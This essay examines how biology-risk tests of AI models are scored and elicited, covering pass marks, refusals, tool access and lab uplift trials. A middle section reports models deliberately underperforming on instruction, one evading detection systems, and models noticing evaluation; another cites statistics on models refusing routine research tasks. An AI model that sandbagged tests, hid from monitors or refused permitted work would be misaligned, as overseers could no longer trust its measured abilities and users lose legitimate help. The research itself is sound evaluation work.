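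The virologists' low scores may reflect the test's difficulty more than the virologists' ability. Contributors submitted more than 500 questions, and 322 remained after review and testing. SecureBio dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so few easy questions remain. All-or-nothing scoring lowers the scores further. By the rough table above, a virologist who gets 22% of five-statement questions right may judge almost three quarters of the statements correctly, and would probably do far better on routine problems. A model with the same score might know a few obscure facts but lack the routine knowledge that every virologist has.

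The reply is right about the virologists, and a model and a person can get the same score for different reasons, but neither point makes a score of 22% a failure. A test without easy questions cannot show that a model would get easy questions wrong. An evaluator who suspects that it would needs to test the model on some, preferably ones that nearly every virologist answers correctly.

Errors in the answer key are another reason to set the pass mark low. Each VCT answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right in some of those cases, the test gives the most capable models scores that are too low. This could matter for a model just below the pass mark, though it matters little for one that scores 5%.

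Models now score well above the range in which these considerations could support a rule-out. The pre-release GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0% in April 2026 was the second model SecureBio had tested, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist. According to the table, the average virologist's score corresponds to judging roughly 74% of statements correctly, and this model's score to roughly 88%. That is a large difference, but smaller than the difference between their test scores.

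Scores have not risen with every later model. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of its biological and chemical risk tests except a set of virology questions from SecureBio that require selecting every true statement. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically on virology. Developers still use the VCT. The model card for Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August, lists it with multiple-choice questions from WMDP and LAB-Bench and the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

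When no suitable people are available, developers sometimes set the pass mark by argument. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must pick which of five designed proteins binds to its target. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level of concern, because errors add up over a project with many steps, so one unreliable step can hold back the whole project. This reasoning is plausible if each step can be tried only once. But someone who can check the result and try up to three times will succeed 87.5% of the time with a method that works half the time, so a lower mark would be safer for that user.

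To pass another test, a model must design DNA sequences that beat those from Ledidi, a free program for the same job, 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short. A free program is a sensible standard because it is what a user would have without the model. The reason for setting the mark at 80% is less clear. A model that won 60% of the time would fail, although it would still help a user who could run both and keep the better design.

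A model that falls short of experts can still help a beginner. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss answered written biology questions very well but fell short of the expert baseline at debugging protocols, even after extra training on protocols with planted errors. To rule out help to beginners, the evaluator would need to base the pass mark on the weakest advisers who can still get a beginner through the work.

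### How many questions a score rests on

Even with a good pass mark, a score slightly below it may be due to the choice of questions. Imagine that a model gets 40% of 108 questions right, the number in OpenAI's rewritten ProtocolQA. The highest long-run score that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the one-sided 95% upper bound, is approximately

0.40 + 1.645 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 108) ≈ 0.48.

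A model whose long-run accuracy on such questions is above 48% would have less than about a 5% chance of scoring 40% or lower.

Whether this upper bound is low enough depends on the pass mark. OpenAI has compared models' scores on these questions with an expert baseline of 54%. The upper bound is below that, so chance is unlikely to explain why the model fell short. But if experts typically score about 54%, roughly half of them would fall short too. If the evaluator lowers the mark to 45% so that most competent people pass, the upper bound is above the mark and the result is inconclusive. With the same score of 40%, the test would need about 260 questions to bring the upper bound down to 45%.

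Raising the pass mark therefore makes the measured-margin condition easier to meet but also makes the test less sensitive. An evaluator who picks the mark after seeing the score can make almost any result look like a clear failure. To prevent this, evaluators should write down the mark and the reason for it beforehand.

Published error margins do not always include the uncertainty from testing a limited sample of questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. The margin is so small that it presumably describes how much the score varies when the model answers the same 322 questions again. An evaluator could use it to predict the score on another run, but not on other virology problems. If the questions are a fair sample of such problems, the standard error from using only 322 could be as large as 2.8 points, about nine times the published figure.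 For their questions about software, Lee and colleagues used a margin that includes this sampling uncertainty, because they wanted to know how likely a model was to choose well on a new task.

A test can also provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, but they come in groups of three about the same protocol, and a model that answers one correctly is more likely to answer the other two correctly. If the correlation between answers in a group is 0.3, the 156 questions provide about as much information as 98 unrelated ones. The upper bound for a score of 40% then rises from about 46% to 48%, which would take it above a pass mark of 47%.

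## Checking that a low score reflects inability

A model can score far below a sensible pass mark and still have the capability. It may have refused half the questions, reached its output limit before giving an answer, or lacked a search tool that every user has. To meet the full-effort condition, evaluators have to check for such causes before they conclude from a low score that the model lacks the capability.

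Much of the current practice comes from guidelines published in 2024 by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR sorts failures by how easily they could be fixed. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a bug fix, a better tool or a small amount of training would remove it. Examples include software that accidentally cuts off the instructions and a model that refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs, such as a model checking every step so carefully that it never finishes, fall between the two, and fixing them for one kind of task may cause problems on another.

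METR advises evaluators to correct every spurious failure, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. Evaluators should try to overcome real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave uncorrected any that still occur in the test. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

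For a written test of laboratory knowledge, the checks might run as follows, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Sign that the low score may be misleading |
|---|---|
| Read the failed answers | Answers that stop halfway, or the same simple slip again and again |
| Separate refusals from wrong answers | Many refusals, or refusals concentrated in one topic |
| Allow the tools a user would have | A much higher score with search, images or ordinary software |
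| Try several prompts and more thinking time | Large differences between prompts, or a score that is still rising at the longest time |
| Train on similar questions | A large gain from a little training |
| Repeat on the final model | A released version that differs from the tested one |

### Reading the failed answers

Suppose a model answers 100 short-answer questions about why a student's bacteria failed to glow. It gets 30 right, and the pass mark is 45. An evaluator reads the 70 failures and finds that 50 are wrong about the biology. In another 8, the model named the right cause in words that the grading software did not recognize. The last 12 break off mid-sentence because the evaluator had set the length limit too low. Correcting the grading raises the score to 38, and if the model gets 7 of the 12 unfinished questions right on a second run, it passes.

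According to METR, a spurious failure caused by a model's habits rather than a bug should recur in much the same form, and an attentive person without special expertise should be able to notice and correct it. In a similar case, when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on *ABC-Bench*, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted code with the wrong indentation. A user would see the error message and ask for a correction, so this kind of failure is weak evidence that the model can't help.

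Averages can hide problems too. METR gives the example of a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at the same task. The average is 3.3, but the model comes close to full marks twice. Perhaps the low scores arise because the instructions have two reasonable readings or the software sometimes crashes. Low scores on easy questions are another warning sign, because the evaluators may not have drawn out what the model can do.

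Reading the transcripts can also expose a faulty test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model must find the working protein among five candidates without knowing how many work. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some interim versions of Astra had inferred from a label in the test environment that only one worked. The finished Astra, the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released, scored 0%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring the test. It also revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured that evaluation.

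### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse some questions about biology, and many add filters that block an answer before the user sees it. Both can make a strong model look weak. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and more than half of those on its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. On the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing and outscored every expert on both tests. If SecureBio had counted refusals as errors, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% on the pathogen test even if all its answers were correct.

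Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. There are three common ways to score it:

- refusals as errors: a(1 − r)
- refusals left out: a
- refusals as successes: a(1 − r) + r

Suppose another model takes the test about glowing bacteria and refuses 60 of the 100 questions because they mention antibiotic resistance. It gets 28 of the other 40 right. If refusals count as errors, it scores 28%, far below the pass mark of 45%, and an evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that the model lacks the capability. It scores 70% if refusals are left out, and 88% if they count as correct answers.

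If the model had answered every question, its score would have been between 28% and 88%. The width of that range always equals the share of questions refused. A model can be safely ruled out only if the top of its range is below the pass mark. With a pass mark of 45%, a model that refuses more than 45% of the questions can't be ruled out, even if it gets all the others wrong.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its main scores and flags models that refuse more than a quarter of a test. This is fairer than counting refusals as errors, but it assumes the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the others. Suppose a third model answers 60 general questions and gets 24 right, or 40%. It refuses 40 questions about resistance genes, and a version trained not to refuse gets 32 of those right. Had the model answered every question, it would have scored 56%, but leaving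 out the refusals gives 40% and a false rule-out. If the refused questions had been the hardest ones, leaving them out would have overstated the model's ability, which is a less dangerous mistake.

Models rarely refuse questions at random. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The score is therefore most likely to omit the questions closest to the capability that worries developers.

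Refusals aren't always more common for dangerous requests, though. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that models refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, compared with 1% to 62% of tasks that imitated threats. Most of the refusals came from filters in the developers' interfaces rather than from the models themselves. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found far fewer refusals of harmless questions, and even the most cautious model answered 75% of them. The two groups used different prompts, and LatchBio tested agents carrying out tasks. An evaluator therefore has to check which questions a model refused on the test at hand rather than assume the pattern from another test.

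OpenAI takes the cautious approach and counts refusals as successes. It used four tests to judge whether Astra could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats:

| Test | Original score | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA with short answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
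| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra passes the test of tacit knowledge depends on the scoring rule. The test has 60 questions, and the scores under the two rules differ by 16 questions. Leaving those 16 out would give 86%, which is also above the threshold. On ProtocolQA, Astra falls short under either rule, but the threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score, so about four in five experts would also fall short. OpenAI treats Astra as having reached its "High" level in biology and chemistry.

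Counting refusals as successes is useful only for setting an upper limit on a model's ability, because a model that refused every question would score 100% even if it knew none of the answers. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training that made the model refuse more, rather than to greater ability.

A refusal can also contain an answer. SecureBio found that on some protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused, proposed a safer alternative, and then gave suggestions that met the original task's requirements. On one task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned points. An evaluator who discards everything after the refusal would miss help that a user could read.

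The best remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. But even this version may not show the model's best performance. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a well-studied human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the right choice when the aim is to rule out a capability.

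### Tools, prompts and thinking time

The model should have web search during the test if the users being considered would have it, along with any images or software they could supply. Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to restrict a tool. When OpenAI gave models a browser for ProtocolQA, it blocked sites where they could have found the original protocols, so that they had to find the error themselves. A low score under that restriction is some evidence of weak troubleshooting, but a user who can open those sites has more help than the test allowed.

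The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. A model asked "Why is nothing glowing?" may reply with the first cause it generates. If the prompt asks it to list possible causes, compare each with what the student saw and then choose, it may find the right one. Evaluators should try several such prompts on practice questions and use the best one on the test. If they try 20 prompts on the test itself and keep the highest score, luck will raise it a little. That error makes it safer to conclude from a low score that a model lacks the ability, but it would make a comparison between models unreliable.

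Evaluators can plot the score against the amount of computation the model uses to see whether more thinking time would help. Suppose the pass mark is 45%, and a model gets 30% at the ordinary setting, 37% with four times as much computation and 44% with sixteen times as much. The evaluators can't rule out the capability, because the score is still rising and another fourfold increase would probably take it past the pass mark. If the scores were 30%, 32% and 32%, more computation probably wouldn't bring the model up to the pass mark.

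As another way to use more computation, Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This did not improve its scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggests that the remaining errors there were not random.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Training on similar questions is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone with enough skill and money can do the same after release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues did a worst-case study. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect biology data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

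They trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing and to make better use of a web browser while it reasoned. The training data included the public test questions and private material on tacit knowledge. They added the protocols with planted errors because, in early experiments, debugging was the skill furthest below the expert level.

The group then ran four tests of its own: ProtocolQA with short answers, TroubleshootingBench, the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and a test that required long written answers about biological risk. The released model scored about 0% on the long answers because it always refused, while experts scored about 20%. After the extra training, the model beat the experts, so its original score did not reflect inability.

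Debugging protocols remained the exception. The trained model was one point better than o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. On four SecureBio tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, another open model, with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the end of refusals. Much of the shortfall in the first scores therefore came from what METR calls spurious failures.

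OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, so it took the comparison as support for releasing gpt-oss. According to the model card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. The researchers acknowledge that the training dataset was fairly small, that the software around the model was simple, and that they did not try to restore the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The other open models also had no comparable extra training, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them.

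METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, 9 of which OpenAI said it adopted. METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so the case that o3 was below "High" seemed to depend heavily on it. OpenAI responded with the planted-error protocols. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability, and to show how scores changed with more computation. OpenAI published results for a version with only the refusals removed, and plots of score against computation for one evaluation.

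A further check showed that an earlier version of the ProtocolQA test had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. But OpenAI did not publish its criteria for rating a model "High". It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" without sharing them or the reasons for them, so outsiders could not check how far below "High" the trained model was.

The final check is to repeat the important tests on the version that people will use. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and they warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released model. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 before release, with the biology filters off. Turning the filters off is right for measuring capability, but later training could still change the result. Briefly retesting the final version on the questions where the model came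 closest to the pass mark would catch a large change.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These answers can look like ordinary mistakes, so reading transcripts and counting refusals may not reveal them.

OpenAI tested whether its models could deliberately underperform by instructing them to. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy on 400 questions from the WMDP benchmark from 84.8% to 68.9%. Astra was much better than Sol at hiding this from detection systems, and OpenAI concluded that it likely could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. Because the models were following instructions, these results are not evidence that either has held back on a biology test of its own accord.

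The finding affects OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below "Critical" in biology, but not its decision to treat Astra as "High", the level below, because high scores support that decision. The "Critical" level concerns help to experts with novel threats and work that needs no human intervention. OpenAI ruled it out based on four tests of biological prediction, on which Astra scored below the company's thresholds. OpenAI also ran helpful-only versions on three of the tests, which addresses refusals but would not necessarily remove deliberate underperformance.

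According to Redwood Research, if a model dislikes dangerous tasks in general, the dislike will probably show up during training for helpfulness and be trained away. A model that holds back only on a few important tests may never do so during that training, so the training would not correct it. But such selective underperformance can also produce odd scores. A strong model is worth investigating if it misses easy questions while answering harder ones, or scores well below a weaker predecessor. When Redwood Research's essay appeared, its author did not think models could underperform this selectively, but the Astra results make that harder to assume.

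A model that recognizes a test could also behave differently in it. Apollo Research found that in tests of deception and sabotage, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. A model will often recognize a multiple-choice biology question as a test too, but that alone does not mean it will make less effort, since developers train models to do well on exam questions.

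Written tests have an advantage here because their right answers are known. Evaluators can train the model on some of the questions, penalizing every wrong answer, deliberate or not, and then test it on the rest. If the model was holding back on both sets, its score on the second set should rise. Redwood Research points out that this can fail if the model holds back only on the questions it was not trained on, or if the training does not change its behaviour enough. For open-ended questions, the graders must also be able to recognize a better answer.

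Even a small chance of deliberate failure weakens a rule-out. In the earlier Bayes example, a failed test left a 1.4% chance that the model was capable. If capable models had a 5% chance of failing on purpose, that chance would rise to about 2.6%. There is no good measurement of how often models fail on purpose, so an evaluator has to estimate the rate by judgement.

### How much elicitation is enough

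Evaluators can always try one more prompt, so they need a standard for when to stop. Based on Redwood Research's comparison of testers with attackers, described earlier, they should at least match the attackers they stand in for. If people can reach a model only through the developer's service, evaluators need to match what attackers can do with prompts, tools, repeated attempts and any training the service offers. For an open-weight model, they also need to match what attackers could achieve by retraining it.

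The relevant effort includes work that novices can borrow from others. Many novices get less than a model's best performance on their own, but they can copy a prompt from someone more skilled or download a modified model. Wallace and colleagues note that versions of many open models with the refusals removed are already public. METR raises the harder case of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open model for its own work and then publishes the result. A novice who downloaded that model would benefit from far more effort than their own, and OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker did not cover this case.

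Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, and Apollo tested Astra for three days. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss were limited to what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Users can keep trying for as long as a model is available, which is indefinitely if its weights are open. Developers' own teams can start earlier and know the training methods better, so a short outside test alone should not be the basis for ruling out a capability.

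METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It also suggests having another team test that declaration later by trying to find one. If the second team gets a much higher score with a simple change, the evaluators should withdraw their conclusion that the model lacks the capability and recheck other low scores they obtained in the same way.

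## Comparing test scores with results in real laboratories

Careful elicitation shows a model's best score, but only laboratory results can show whether that score predicts anything about laboratory work. Few such results exist. The largest public study is a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in detail in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

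### How the Active Site trial worked

From June 26 to August 22, 2025, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and language models. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them, while firewalls blocked their access to language models. The other group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models.

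Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and questions about cloning. One of the models was o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists who took the VCT. The trial therefore comes close to directly testing how much models with high scores on these benchmarks help a beginner in the laboratory.

The participants had five tasks, which together model the way biologists make a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials:

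- measure small volumes accurately with a pipette
- thaw human cells and keep them healthy through three passages
- join DNA fragments into two plasmids (molecular cloning)
- produce a harmless virus that carries a gene for a green fluorescent protein
- measure the amount of a particular RNA in a sample

The main outcome, which the group registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment, and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but nobody could help them.

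Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. The rounded percentages were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

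| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

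None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059, which means a gap this large in the models' favour would arise about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P value was 0.025. That comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of outcomes they tested, so the evidence is weaker than the P value suggests. People with models also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

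Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to pool all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the analysis's assumptions hold. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

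The group also divided every task except pipetting into steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the people with models succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning. In the RNA task, for example, 18% of the people with models reached the intermediate milestone, compared with 9% of the others. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. In a separate analysis of progress, the estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

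### Why high scores did not carry over

The novices in this trial could not work like virologists even with access to o3, which had scored well on the VCT. The trial supports the view that high scores are weak evidence for ruling in laboratory capability. It provides no direct evidence about whether low scores can rule it out, because every model in the trial had scored well.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on cloning questions, yet cloning was the only task on which people with models did worse than people without them. Participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 DNA fragments, along with the reagents to join them. The models often generated wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were about as likely to request the correct ones.

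This task required a whole set of choices to be right together, unlike the narrow questions in Cloning Scenarios. CloningQA involves complete plans, so it is much closer to what the participants needed. A low score on a test like that might have predicted their difficulty.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and they conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This is fairly encouraging for written tests, because a test can detect wrong advice if it covers the kind of help that novices need. If the models had given perfect advice and the novices had failed only through clumsiness, no written test of the models could have predicted the failures.

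Rodriguez and colleagues also illustrate how the advice has changed. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, but a 2026 model gets both right, and the advice has become more accurate overall. This is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models, though better advice doesn't guarantee that novices would succeed with it.

The participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% apparently never uploaded a photograph, even though judging cells by eye is a large part of cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

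Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. They also think more skilled users might have got more out of the same models. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. Trained scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

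### Which task is easier?

To rule out a capability with a test, evaluators have to judge that the test is easier than the real task. The trial shows how unreliable such judgements can be, because Hong and colleagues had to estimate the success rates to decide how many people to recruit, and they based their estimates on pilot simulations.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Observed | Assumed, with models | Observed |
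|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast 12.0% for the core tasks without models and 27.0% with them. These figures were closer but still too high.

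Three times as many people in the internet group succeeded at cell culture as at cloning, although the planners had assumed that cloning would be slightly easier. The planners had also assumed that models would help most with cloning, raising success by 27 percentage points, and hardly at all with cell culture, but the results were closer to the reverse.

Hong and colleagues write that cell culture went much better than anticipated, even though people traditionally rely on a teacher to learn sterile technique and how to judge cells. Their own planning figure for the internet group was almost exactly right, so they were presumably comparing the result with what experts generally believe. More than half of these beginners learned cell culture from the internet, so an evaluator who expected it to stop most of them because it takes skilled hands and eyes would have been wrong.

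This affects rule-outs. Even if a model failed every question about cell culture, a user like these participants would still have about a 55% chance of success, because the internet is a good substitute for the model's advice. For cloning, most people failed with the internet alone, so the no-substitute condition is easier to meet. Before the trial, an evaluator could easily have assumed that cloning was the easier task. Claims that one task is "clearly easier" than another should therefore rest on measured success rates wherever possible.

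### What the trial could have missed

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If that effect were a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as Active Site had. They also recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data exclude an effect of a specified size, instead of treating the lack of a significant difference as reassurance.

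Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect large enough to matter. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval for the core tasks is 2.62, so a fivefold improvement is hard to reconcile with the data for these people and these models, though a twofold improvement remains possible.

Several features of the trial made the work easier than it would be outside the trial. The organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks, especially cloning. Participants did each task separately and never had to use their own product from one step in the next. Other features made the work harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. A determined person outside the trial might have more time, a knowledgeable friend or better prompts.

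Results on one task can also affect results on another. Participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so an advantage in the first task could produce one in the second. The models also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. All of the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

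Earlier hands-on studies provide much less evidence. According to Hong and colleagues, they are rare, and most had ten or fewer participants, covered a short period, or both. Suppose that in such a pilot, all five people with a model succeed and two of the five without one do. Given seven successes in total, even a gap this large in the model's favour would occur about 8% of the time if the model made no difference. A pilot can reveal unclear instructions or a task that takes twice as long as planned, but it can't measure uplift of the size that Active Site found.

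### Novices answering questions on a computer

Novices gained much more from models when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and *ABC-Bench*, and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models beat experts using the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

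The computer study used largely the same models as Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain much of the contrast between its fourfold gain and the trial's gain of about 1.4-fold. The tasks differed far more. Participants in the computer study answered benchmark questions, so the study measured scores on a proxy test. It shows that a novice with a model can score much better on such a test, but the trial shows that better laboratory results do not necessarily follow.

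Some of the contrast comes from using ratios, though. The questions were difficult, and a low starting score leaves room for a large ratio. If accuracy rises from 5% to 21%, the ratio is about 4 and the gain is 16 percentage points. In the trial's cell culture task, success rose by 14 points, but the ratio was only 1.25 because so many people succeeded without a model. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.8. The use of ratios can't explain the results for cloning, where a fivefold increase was possible and the success rate was slightly lower with models.

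The computer study has its own weaknesses. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, with access to models on some tasks but not others. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Some participants had already written prompts or evaluated models, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and the models often did better than novices who used them. The novices therefore didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. These were written questions that required no physical skill, so difficulty with handwork can't be the only reason why models help less than their scores suggest.

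Other studies without laboratory work found smaller effects. Vaccaro and colleagues collected public studies in which people used models for planning and research tasks related to biological threats. The reported uplift ratios ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Most of the studies did not publish their data, and several did not state the number of participants. OpenAI's study, one of the better documented, had 100 participants in four groups and found a ratio of 1.15, which was not significant.

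### A robot running a model's code

A written or simulated test can also underestimate results in the laboratory. One task in *ABC-Bench* requires a model to write code for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. *ABC-Bench* also tested this with a real robot, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a commercial kit that comes with harmless DNA for testing. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* dates the test to June 2025.

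A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the locations and concentrations of the materials, and webcam photographs of the robot's deck. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. If the code produced an error message, the assistant passed it to the model and asked for a correction. Most errors involved the exact names of plates or the commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once. Once the code loaded without errors, the robot ran it unchanged. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs assembled the DNA correctly.

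The model succeeded more often with the real robot than in the simulated test. The group's explanation is that the model did not always check its code thoroughly in the simulation, although it had the software to do so, while in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the code worked. An evaluator who had seen only low simulated scores might have been falsely reassured that the model couldn't do the job.

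Three successes in three attempts are too few to show how reliable the method is. A system with a 37% success rate would still succeed in all three attempts about 5% of the time. The other tasks in the benchmark involve designing DNA on a computer, and the group did not test those designs in a laboratory. SecureBio says the benchmark covers a small part of what a dangerous project would require.

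The robot task also shows why a low score may not rule out a broader capability. Nine human experts, all with experience in both molecular biology and programming, averaged only 0.20 out of 1. Some made programming mistakes that would not have stopped them from joining the same DNA by hand. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model can't help with DNA assembly in general, though it is better evidence that they can't program the robot.

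### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk from AI in four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are arguments from first principles, tests of models, uplift studies in real laboratories, and incidents or near misses. It compares tests of models to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which are more informative than theory but less informative than a trial in patients. It leaves out demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a model, because they help communicate evidence but should not replace it.

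SecureBio considers Active Site's the only uplift study so far that is large enough. Because a badly designed study can miss a real effect, the ranking holds only for studies of similar quality. A clear failure on an easy test of a necessary step may be better evidence for ruling out a capability than a laboratory trial too small to detect an effect.

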